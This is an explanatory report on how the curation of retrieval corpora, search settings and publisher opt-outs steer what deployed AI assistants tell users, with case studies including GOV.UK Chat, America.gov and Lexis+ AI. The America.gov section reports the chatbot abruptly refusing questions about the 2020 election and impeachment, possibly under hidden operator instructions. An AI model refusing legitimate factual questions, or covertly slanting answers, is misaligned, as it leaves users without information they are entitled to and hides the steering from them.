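# Curating retrieval corpora to steer the behaviour of deployed AI models

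## How retrieved documents reach an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents related to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Without retrieval, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. That knowledge ends at the date of training and includes no private files. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give both limits as reasons for retrieval, along with models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. The documents a system can fetch make up its retrieval corpus, or collection. Whoever chooses those documents has some influence over what the system tells its users, without having to change the model.

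The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a model of 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, then swapped that copy for another without changing the model's weights. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy, it named the 2016 leader 70% of the time, and with the 2018 copy, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time. When the copy and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The test shows that a corpus can control an answer, but not how often it does, because the model was tiny by current standards and the list included only offices on which the two copies should disagree.

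A system's behaviour includes the facts it states, its viewpoints (which side of a contested question an answer favours, or which people it picks as examples), the values it expresses about what is right or important, and its refusals to answer. Viewpoints can shift while every fact stays correct. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for a famous singer. Michael Jackson and Whitney Houston are both good answers, but a system that nearly always retrieves men has a skew that fact-checking would not catch.

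### From document to index

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents and converts them to clean text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, dates and authorship as separate labels, which can later restrict a search. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's documentation for its document search service, describes filters by region, date range or filename that apply before any comparison of meaning, so a file outside the filter cannot reach the answer, however well it fits the question.

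Software then cuts each document into passages, often called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. OpenAI's service defaults to passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each passage repeats 400 tokens of its neighbour so that less context is lost at the cut, though some still is. Germany's data protection authorities warn in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that cutting at a fixed length can destroy connections of meaning in the text. A rule may end up in one passage and its exception in the next, and a search may then find only the rule.

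The next component is the embedder, a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An older version of OpenAI's file search used 256 numbers per passage. The vectors go into the index, the searchable data structure built from the corpus. Large indexes use approximate search methods, which find close vectors quickly without comparing the question to every entry.

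The embedder affects which documents are retrieved. The German authorities advise operators with German documents to pick an embedder trained on German, because others may retrieve less relevant passages. Many operators also keep a keyword index beside the vectors. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, explain that operators do this because keyword search is often safer for names, identifiers and other rare terms, while embeddings catch passages that express the same idea in different words.

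### Matching the question to passages

When a question arrives, the same embedder turns it into a vector. Some systems first rewrite the question into a form that searches better. The index then scores passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The length of each vector, written |q| or |d|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

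OpenAI gives scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0.65 even though it shares no words with the question, while a sentence about a delicious moon cake shares several words and scores 0.28.

Comparing vectors is fast because the system has computed the passages' vectors in advance, but it is fairly crude because the embedder processes each passage without the question. A model that takes in the question and passage together measures relevance better, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that running one over a whole collection for every question would take far too much computation. The common compromise is reranking, in which vector comparison picks a shortlist and the slower model reorders it. In the pipeline of *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a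 language model trained for ranking reorders the shortlist, and only the top part goes forward. A reranker adds little if it measures the same thing as the first step. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a limited effect from one that also relied on cosine similarity.

The software now assembles the model's input. In a typical layout shown by Jurafsky and Martin, the retrieved passages come first, followed by a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and then the question. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole input and the answer so far. Many systems add citations. The number of passages, usually written k, must be limited because the input has a maximum length and, as Tang and colleagues note, models use long inputs less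 well. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results by default and allows up to 50.

This procedure does not confine the model to the retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues used its parametric knowledge to answer correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. That knowledge can also introduce claims that the operator never included in the collection. The German authorities caution that this can happen even when the operator wants the model to supply only the wording.

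### An example with five documents

Suppose a housing association runs an assistant for its tenants, and a tenant asks, "May I keep a dog in my flat?" The collection holds five documents, each short enough to form a single passage. The documents and their scores are invented.

| Document | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 ban | Tenants may not keep dogs in their flats. | 0.91 |
| Lead rule | Dogs must be on a lead in the courtyard. | 0.78 |
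| Permit rule | Tenants who need an assistance dog can apply for a permit. | 0.74 |
| Deposit rule | Damage by pets comes out of the deposit. | 0.52 |
| Bin notice | The bins go out on Tuesday morning. | 0.15 |

A two-number example shows how such a score is calculated. If the question's vector is (4, 3) and the 2019 ban's is (8, 15), their dot product is 4 × 8 + 3 × 15 = 77 and their lengths are 5 and 17. The score is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, 77 / (5 × 17) ≈ 0.91. If the bin notice's vector is (−8, 15), its length is also 17, but its dot product with the question is only 13, so the score drops to about 0.15.

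With k set to two, the ban and the lead rule reach the model. The other three documents might as well not exist for this question. Small changes then have these effects, each starting from the original five documents:

| Change | Passages that reach the model | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2019 ban, lead rule | No. |
| Remove the 2019 ban | Lead rule, permit rule | Unclear, perhaps yes: dogs need a lead, and assistance dogs a permit. |
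| Add a 2026 rule allowing one dog with written consent (score 0.88) | 2019 ban, 2026 rule | Depends on how the model handles the contradiction. |
| Replace the 2019 ban with the 2026 rule | 2026 rule, lead rule | Yes, with written consent. |
| Raise k to three | 2019 ban, lead rule, permit rule | No, but you can apply for a permit for an assistance dog. |

If the ban is removed, the next passage takes its place in the model's input. The lead rule, which was harmless beside the ban, then reads like evidence that dogs are welcome. Adding the new rule without removing the old one creates a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between two retrieved texts (the term also covers a clash between retrieved text and parametric knowledge). Whether the model gives the tenant the current rule may then depend on whether the input includes the dates. The last row matters most to a blind tenant, who gets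 a different answer even though no document has changed. Curating a collection therefore has to cover its search settings as well as its contents.

### Closed collections and the open web

The housing association has a closed collection, meaning that one responsible institution admitted every document in it. The German authorities assume this arrangement in their guidance, with a single organisation running the whole system on its own premises. Open-web retrieval instead draws on a search engine's index of the public web, where anyone can publish and the institution running the assistant has not approved each page individually. The matching works on similar principles in both cases. Jurafsky and Martin use "collection" for anything from the entire web to one person's files.

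Operators of open-web systems have some control, but it is coarse. OpenAI's web search tool lets a developer list up to 100 permitted domains or up to 100 blocked ones, according to its documentation. The sample code there permits five health sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Even with only five permitted sites, the collection is not closed, because their publishers keep adding and rewriting pages without consulting the developer.

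### Fixed pipelines and agents

In the systems described so far, a designer sets the order of the steps. Tang and colleagues call this a pipeline, even when it contains loops, and use "agent" only for a system in which the model determines during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The model generates reasoning about what information is missing, writes a search query, receives passages and repeats until it has enough to give a final answer.

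Commercial web search now largely works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude decides when to search and can search more than once within one request. OpenAI's current tool also leaves the choice to the model, but an older interface always searches before answering.

In the housing example, an agent that had retrieved the ban might then search for exceptions and find the permit rule, which the fixed pipeline with k at two never delivered. It might also skip the search and answer from parametric knowledge. This variability makes a curator's work harder to check. With a fixed pipeline, the association can run a few hundred likely questions and list the passages each one retrieves. An agent's searches depend on text the model writes along the way, so such a list probably covers less of what will happen in use. Tang and colleagues do not treat more model control as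 always better, since a fixed workflow can be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

### Training-time alignment

Developers can also shape behaviour through training-time alignment, which changes the model's weights through the choice of training data, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly raw web text. It picks up facts, styles and attitudes from that text, so the selection of text already affects its behaviour. In *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* (notes from a Stanford course), Liu describes a further stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which developers train on smaller, curated mixtures of data.

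Fine-tuning then uses example requests paired with good responses. According to a 2026 lecture at Georgia Tech, these curated sets contain thousands to millions of examples, and training reduces −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the request, yₜ the next token of the example response and y₍<t₎ the tokens before it. This raises the probability of each token in the example response until the model imitates responses of that kind. If the examples include refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is derived from human preferences or, where a task has a verifiable answer, from an automatic check. Course slides from the University of Washington (2026) list personality and values among the things that developers instil after pretraining.

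Changes to a model's weights affect every later conversation, including those in which the system retrieves nothing. The German authorities explain that the system assembles retrieved text afresh for each question, without changing what the model has learned. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, according to Tang and colleagues. It also requires access to the weights, which the providers of many commercial models withhold, so a housing association that rents such a model can rewrite its five documents but cannot retrain the model.

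## Collections chosen by one institution

One person could check the housing association's five documents in a few minutes. A national government publishes hundreds of thousands of pages, written by many departments over many years, so it needs rules about which pages an assistant may use, and people to apply those rules. Corpus governance means the rules, people and procedures that determine what is added to a retrieval corpus and what is removed.

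The simplest way to start is to have staff pick the pages. The US Department of Agriculture planned to do this for a prototype it developed with Arizona State University. In ASU AI Cloud Innovation Center's *AI-Powered Public Inquiry Chatbot*, a department official says staff would finish reviewing the department's websites, decide which pages to include and run a short pilot before planning who would own the content and how to refresh it. That order may be harmless in a pilot of a few weeks, but an assistant in permanent use needs both plans from the start.

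### How GOV.UK Chat selects its pages

The British government instead built its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, on a publishing system that already had owners and rules. The assistant answers questions in the government's mobile app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023. It released the tool quietly in March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, as it announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The tool draws on 80,000 pages of guidance, out of about 700,000 pages on the whole site, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

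Software selects the chatbot's pages from the website by document type, so nobody has to nominate them individually. Departments write the pages for the website, where each must meet a user need or fulfil a statutory duty to publish, according to *Withdrawing or unpublishing content, and content from previous governments*. The developers keep the list of admitted types in one configuration file, according to their documentation, *govuk-chat*, and a short command prints it for colleagues who do not know the technical format. A single edit to that file could therefore add or remove thousands of pages.

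The main purpose of the filter is to keep out personal data. Departments sometimes have legal reasons to publish such data, and a news article may give details of someone's criminal conviction. GDS explains in its official record of the tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, that it removes documents whose metadata (labels such as document type) suggest that they contain personal data. It also removes content that it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Filtering by metadata is simple to do and easy to explain, but it can discard a useful page that names nobody and let through a page that names someone. GDS therefore also checks the answers for personal data before users see them.

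Filtering left about 100,000 pages, which the software had cut into roughly 700,000 passages, according to estimates in the October 2025 record. The figure of 80,000, from seven months later, counts guidance pages. The two figures may differ because they count different things or because the index changes daily.

The software also leaves out Welsh versions of pages, because it indexes only pages in English. In its privacy notice for the tool, also called *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS says the chatbot cannot access government websites outside GOV.UK, such as the Office for National Statistics website, or online services such as the one for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

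Metadata also affects the ranking of the pages that remain. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service describes reviewing every document type on the site and developing a set of weights with content design specialists. The ranking considers similarity in meaning alongside these weights, which favour more current and relevant types of content. Even a small weight can change which documents reach the model. Suppose the housing association multiplied the score of every document about tenants' entitlements by 1.1. The permit rule for assistance dogs would rise from 0.74 to 0.81 and overtake the lead rule at 0.78, so with k at two it would reach the model.

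GDS also splits pages at their headings instead of at a fixed length. Each passage comes with a description of its page and the headings above it, so the model is less likely to receive a rule without information about whom it applies to.

### Owners, updates and retirement

Each page on GOV.UK carries tags for one or more organisations, and normally only those organisations can change it. The exception is "mainstream" content, which GDS's content team maintains, usually making changes when a tagged organisation asks for them. If several organisations share a page, *Manage existing GOV.UK content* tells their content teams to agree on changes. The official record names GDS's Director of Products and Services as the senior official responsible for the chatbot. Someone reporting an error in an answer could therefore contact either the department that wrote the page or the team that selected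 it.

Updates arrive automatically. When someone publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a message to the chatbot's software, and *govuk-chat* sets out what follows:

1. The software checks whether it already holds a newer version of the page, because messages can arrive out of order.
2. It checks that the page is in English, has a supported format and is still current. If any of these conditions fails, it deletes everything it had indexed from that address.
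3. It cuts the page into passages and compares them with those in the index.
4. It computes new vectors only for the passages that have changed.

These frequent changes were one reason to choose retrieval. *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived government page about the project, concludes that retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning when the content changes this often. However, after an error that the developers did not anticipate, the software discards the message without retrying, because someone will have to fix the code first. The index could then keep the old text while the website shows the new one.

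According to *Withdraw or unpublish standard content types*, "managing editors" in each organisation have permission to withdraw or unpublish a page. A withdrawn page stays at its address under a banner explaining that it is out of date. It disappears from GOV.UK's own search but can still appear in Google's results, according to *Retire outdated content*. GOV.UK Chat deletes withdrawn pages from its index, so an assistant that searches the open web might still retrieve a page about an expired scheme when GOV.UK Chat no longer can. Unpublishing takes the page off the site altogether, and the guidance reserves it for cases such as publication by mistake, defamation or personal details.

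Under the guidance, a page qualifies for withdrawal if it would get in the way of a non-specialist. One example is an old announcement about a benefit that ranks above the page on how to claim it. The housing association's 2019 ban caused much the same problem when it outranked the rule that replaced it.

After a change of government, news articles, speeches and policy papers from ministerial departments automatically receive a label saying they date from a previous government, and editors then need GDS's help to change them. The chatbot is restricted to guidance, so most of this political material should stay out of its answers.

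No software detects when a change in the world has made a page wrong. Editors can set a review date, and *Content maintenance* describes the reminder email that follows. The publishing software can also list overdue pages. But an overdue page is still indexed as current, so the chatbot keeps using it until an editor acts.

### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots before the launch and reported them in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Assessed accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics.

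Subject experts and automated tools, including language models, judged the chatbot's answers. In the first pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the tool's scope. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question, so a score of 90% does not mean that one answer in ten contained a falsehood.

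The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer. In an in-app survey, 73% of respondents found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, though these percentages appear to come from only 45 responses.

The rise from 76% to 90% cannot be credited to the collection alone. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better underlying models. The first version used the same technology as ChatGPT, and the current one uses Anthropic's Claude. Meanwhile, the team tested different embedders, introduced the document weights, rewrote the instructions to the model and added a step that sorts questions by type. It also let the chatbot ask for clarification of ambiguous questions. To measure the collection's contribution, the team would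 have to ask the same model the same questions, changing only the collection, as Lewis and colleagues did with their two copies of Wikipedia. The published accounts of the pilots contain no such comparison.

The chatbot's refusals also depend heavily on parts of the system outside the collection. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and another checks the answer afterwards. GDS reports that these safeguards stopped all 508 attempts users made during the pilots to trick the chatbot into inappropriate or harmful responses. The sorting step also recognises requests for advice, which the chatbot declines even if the collection holds relevant pages.

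### America.gov and Singapore's trial

The US government's counterpart, America.gov, showed within a day how much these other parts matter. President Trump launched it on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a White House design team built the site, that the General Services Administration operates it and that it uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. According to the site, every answer comes from official government websites and includes links. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). That figure is hard to compare with GOV.UK Chat's 80,000 pages because America.gov gives it as a number of "websites", and one website can have thousands of pages.

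On the first day, the chatbot's answers contradicted the president on several subjects. Reporters quoted in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) got answers stating that widespread fraud had not changed the result of the 2020 election and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the site began refusing to answer questions about the election and about his impeachment. The next morning, Lotz also got a refusal, as reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), while a colleague in Arkansas still got the answer that Joe Biden had won. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared.

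The federal records are unlikely to have changed back and forth in those hours, so the cause probably lay elsewhere. Experts Lotz consulted suggested that the questions were close to what the models treat as too political, that Gemini and Grok handle them differently, or that the site was reusing stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. They also thought the operator's guardrails might be steering answers towards the president's views. The headline of Weissert's article attributes the refusals to the White House, but The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

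The episode also shows that a government's collection may not reflect the views of the government in power. Statisticians, scientists and election officials wrote these records over many years, and their pages did not match the claims of the administration that built the chatbot. Even on the second day, the chatbot answered from official price data that inflation under Biden had not been the worst ever. An operator who dislikes such answers can rewrite the pages, drop them from the collection or instruct the model to refuse. An instruction is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to detect, since the pages are public.

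Singapore began testing its own chatbot in August 2026 to make official information more accessible. The government agencies GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division stressed that it does not replace helplines or the officers who talk to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). GDS likewise wants GOV.UK Chat to eventually hand users over to a department's staff when published guidance is not enough.

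### A licensed collection in law

Commercial publishers also run closed collections and sell access to professionals. LexisNexis, for example, offers lawyers an assistant called Lexis+ AI that retrieves from the company's own database of cases, statutes and commentary. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale independently tested several tools, including Lexis+ AI, on just over 200 questions about US law and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and a rival product from Westlaw on about a third, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model used without retrieval.

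Products with a professional collection thus made fewer errors, but they still made some. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents, because the products also differed in their models and instructions. It also covers versions from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's tools.

In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the legal standard for abortion restrictions by applying the test from a Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. A government can retire an outdated page by withdrawing it, but a legal publisher has to keep overruled cases because lawyers still need to read them. The collection must instead label these cases as no longer good law, and the system has to use that label when it ranks passages and writes the answer.

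### A curated knowledge base in China

The China Cyberspace Research Institute, which answers to the country's internet regulator, curated a collection for openly political ends. In 2024 it presented a language model built on President Xi Jinping's political philosophy and other material that follows the government's official position. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, which relies on reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes a "curated knowledge base" with locally generated data. The institute argued that the authority of the corpus guarantees the quality of the model's output.

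This description does not establish how the institute used the documents. "Knowledge base" often means a collection that a system searches when it answers, which would make this a case of retrieval. But The Decoder also discusses the project as part of an effort to restrict training data to texts that agree with the Party's values, and the institute may have used the documents for both. If it trained the model on them, replacing the documents later would not remove the views the model learned from them. At the time of the report, the institute was testing the model internally and had not released it. It is unclear whether the model has since come into wider use, so the project is better evidence of what a state wanted from a curated corpus than of how well the method works.

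### Errors, gaps and viewpoint

One objection to closed collections is that a system built on one inherits its owner's errors, omissions and biases. In its evaluation, the GOV.UK Chat team checks facts against GOV.UK, so if a page states the wrong fee and the chatbot repeats it, the answer counts as accurate. Improving the model or the retrieval would only make the chatbot repeat the mistake more reliably.

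Gaps in the collection are easier to handle than the institution's viewpoint, provided that users are told about them. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, GDS has the chatbot give a partial one and direct the user to the closest guidance. But someone who wants to challenge a benefit decision will receive the government's account of the rules, while a charity that helps people appeal may describe the same rules differently. The user may not learn from the official answer alone which arguments tend to succeed.

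Defenders can reply that users at least know whose account they are reading. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that answers come only from GOV.UK guidance, and each answer links to its source pages. Users can therefore allow for the government's interests, and they know where to report a mistake. When answers draw on the open web, users may never have heard of the publishers behind them.

This advantage depends on how much the owner discloses. On GOV.UK, even government editors cannot see which organisations are tagged on a mainstream page and have to ask GDS. America.gov links to its sources, but the public cannot read the instructions that determine when it refuses. Knowing the owner also does not help a user notice what is absent. A tenant may know that the housing association wrote the rule about dogs but still be unable to tell from the assistant's answer that a court has since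 declared the rule invalid.

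## What AI systems draw from the open web, and who decides

An assistant that searches the open web could find the court ruling missing from the housing association's collection. But the site that published the ruling has to let in the AI company's crawler, a program that fetches pages. A search index has to hold the page, the AI company has to keep it in its own selection, and the model has to write a search that finds it. No single party controls every step, although Google comes close because it runs a search index, several AI products and the model behind them.

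| Decision | Who makes it | What is public | What is mostly not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a company may fetch and use a page | Publisher | Crawler rules, paywalls, announcements of licensing deals | The terms of those deals |
| Which pages the index holds, and in what order | Search company | General advice to site owners | The ranking formula |
| Which results reach the model | AI company | The pages that answers cite | Filters, weights and the results they removed |
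| What to search for and open | The model | The search queries, in some products | Why the model searched or did not |

AI companies publish little about the last two steps, so outsiders rely on audits, in which researchers send a system many questions and record the pages it cites. These audits miss any page that a model reads without citing it.

### Crawler rules and licences

A publisher states its crawler rules in a public text file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the parts of the site they may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, so a paywall is a stronger barrier.

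A publisher that refuses AI training may also be refusing retrieval, depending on how each company has named its crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search, so a newspaper can refuse the first and still appear in search answers. Google offers one setting, Google-Extended, for both purposes in its Gemini assistant, so a publisher that uses it to keep articles out of Gemini's training also stops Gemini from retrieving them.

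Blocking Google-Extended affects which sources Gemini cites. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google's products in December 2025. They found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Google's ordinary search results often listed, including the BBC, Reuters, The New York Times and Nature, and that all 21 blocked Google-Extended.

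Blocking Google-Extended is not supposed to affect AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates from pages it collected for search and shows above its ordinary results. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after accounting for each site's popularity and subject. The finding does not prove that Google penalises these sites, because they may differ in other ways, such as having more paywalls.

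A licence can give an AI system access to pages that a paywall or crawler rule would otherwise block. Under a deal announced in December 2023, for example, the German publisher Axel Springer lets ChatGPT summarise its articles, including some paywalled ones. Companies usually announce such deals but rarely publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a licence also gives a publisher more prominence in answers.

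### What the UK requires of Google

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages it collected for search from its generative AI, including training, fine-tuning and retrieval. Under the decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out, or get around the choice by paying someone else to crawl the site. According to the CMA's summary, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content, give them data on how users engage with it, and take reasonable steps to credit it accurately.

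Most of these duties took effect in early December 2026, six months after the order. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search. By the end of August 2026, it had already released its opt-out for AI features in search to site owners worldwide (Schwartz, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, 2026). This fulfilled a promise to extend the controls beyond the UK, reported in Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). On 1 December, Google added the number of clicks from AI features to its reports for site owners (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026).

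Many publishers wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. Google objected that publishers could then get traffic from AI answers while withholding the training data that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls, partly because it thought extra controls within search would make the choice too complicated. A publisher that wants Gemini to cite its articles therefore has to accept that Google may train on them.

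The order does not require Google to remove content from models it has already trained, and Google may still use opted-out pages that it finds in open-source datasets. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to risk leaving. The regulator acknowledged the concern and said it would bring forward work on a fair exchange of value if needed. For now, a legal right to opt out may change little for sites that depend on Google for readers.

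Grossman and colleagues point out that reputable publishers often opt out by restricting AI crawlers, which also lowers the quality of the answers users get. Restricting crawlers may be in each newspaper's interest, but together these decisions leave AI systems with a poorer collection of sources.

### How much the sources overlap

The CMA will also require Google to rank ordinary search results objectively and share data with third-party services (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). But a page's rank in ordinary results is a poor guide to whether an AI answer will draw on it, even when the same company produces both.

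Grossman and colleagues compared the pages that Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned for the same query. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages on both lists by the number of different pages on either list:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Across the 7,439 queries for which all three products returned sources, the similarity between AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18. Two lists of ten pages have this similarity when they share three pages, because together they contain 17 different pages and 3/17 ≈ 0.18. Gemini's similarity to ordinary results averaged 0.16. Gemini and AI Overviews were the least alike, at 0.11, which corresponds to two shared pages in lists of ten.

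Randomness explains only part of this. When the researchers ran the same queries twice, the two lists had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Small changes in wording also mattered, especially for AI Overviews, whose sources shifted when the researchers added a question mark or replaced "what is" with "what's".

Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results resembled Bing's even less than they resembled those of either AI product. The comparison with Bing covered only 100 queries, but it suggests that people who switched search engines already got very different pages.

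Google's AI Overviews and Gemini drew less on popular sites than ordinary search did. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite content that Google owns, such as YouTube videos.

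Studies disagree on whether this makes the sources worse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results shown with them, but that the cited domains were more credible than those on that page. It covered 55,393 queries, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a later paper that reviews such audits. Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for questions about US politicians. Sites with a questionable credibility rating supplied 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. The share in Gemini was higher, at 15.0%. Ratings existed for only about half the sources, and the questions covered a single subject, so this result is weak evidence about AI Overviews in general.

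Different sources can also lead to similar answers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI summaries from Baidu, China's largest search engine, with Google's summaries in Chinese and English. The source sites overlapped little, but the answers to matching queries had a median cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.81. This shows that the answers covered similar topics, but not that they agreed, because two texts can have similar vectors even when one affirms a claim that the other denies.

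### Which news outlets the systems cite

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The citations came from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025 on a public site where people compare two systems' answers to their own questions. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

Models from the same company cited very similar news sites, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.99. For models from different companies, the similarities were 0.11 to 0.58. The choice of outlets therefore seems to depend more on the company's search system than on which of its models answers, though Yang could not observe these components separately.

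| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

News citations were by far the most concentrated in OpenAI's models, with 22.8% going to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Licensing may partly explain this. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search in October 2024, it named both agencies as partners, along with the Financial Times, Time, The Atlantic, Le Monde and the owner of El País. All seven outlets are among the ten news sites that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data. This does not prove that OpenAI ranks its partners higher, because a search system might favour such large, reputable outlets anyway, and partners are more likely to allow OpenAI's crawler.

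The political figures also need care because Yang used scores based on which outlets registered Democrats and Republicans share on Twitter. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats share it, whatever the cited article says. Most citations went to centrist outlets, and some of the imbalance may reflect which outlets publish freely accessible, well-rated reporting. Still, right-leaning outlets supplied no more than about 1% of news citations at any of the three companies, and the pattern remained when Yang accounted for the topics of the questions.

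In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users' preferences had no significant association with the political leaning or quality of the outlets. Users tended to prefer the longer answer. Tuning a system to these preferences therefore gives a company little incentive to choose better sources.

### When the model searches

These selections affect an answer only if the model searches. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real requests to ChatGPT from early 2026 and found recorded search queries for only 20. The model ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial requests, such as those about what to buy, but for only 2 of the 55 informational ones. For most informational requests in this sample, publishers' permissions and Google's or OpenAI's ranking therefore had no visible part in the answer.

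*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Its 602 prompts, written for research, triggered a search 98.6% of the time on ChatGPT and nearly always on Google and Perplexity. The prompts probably account for much of the difference, since the researchers varied features such as how urgently a question called for recent information, and some prompts asked for sources outright. Neither figure represents ChatGPT's users as a whole, since even Tannenbaum's requests, which came from real users, were few and covered only law, technology, travel and beauty.

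When a model does search, the pages it retrieves appear to affect its answer a good deal. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, also analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models. Across repeated runs of the same question, GPT mentioned a brand about 40 percentage points more often when it cited the brand's own website, and Gemini 49 points more often. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a model that is already going to recommend a brand may look up its website for details.

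### AI-written pages among the sources

AI wrote some of the pages these systems retrieve. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions in English about politics, health and the environment, using each company's public interface. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

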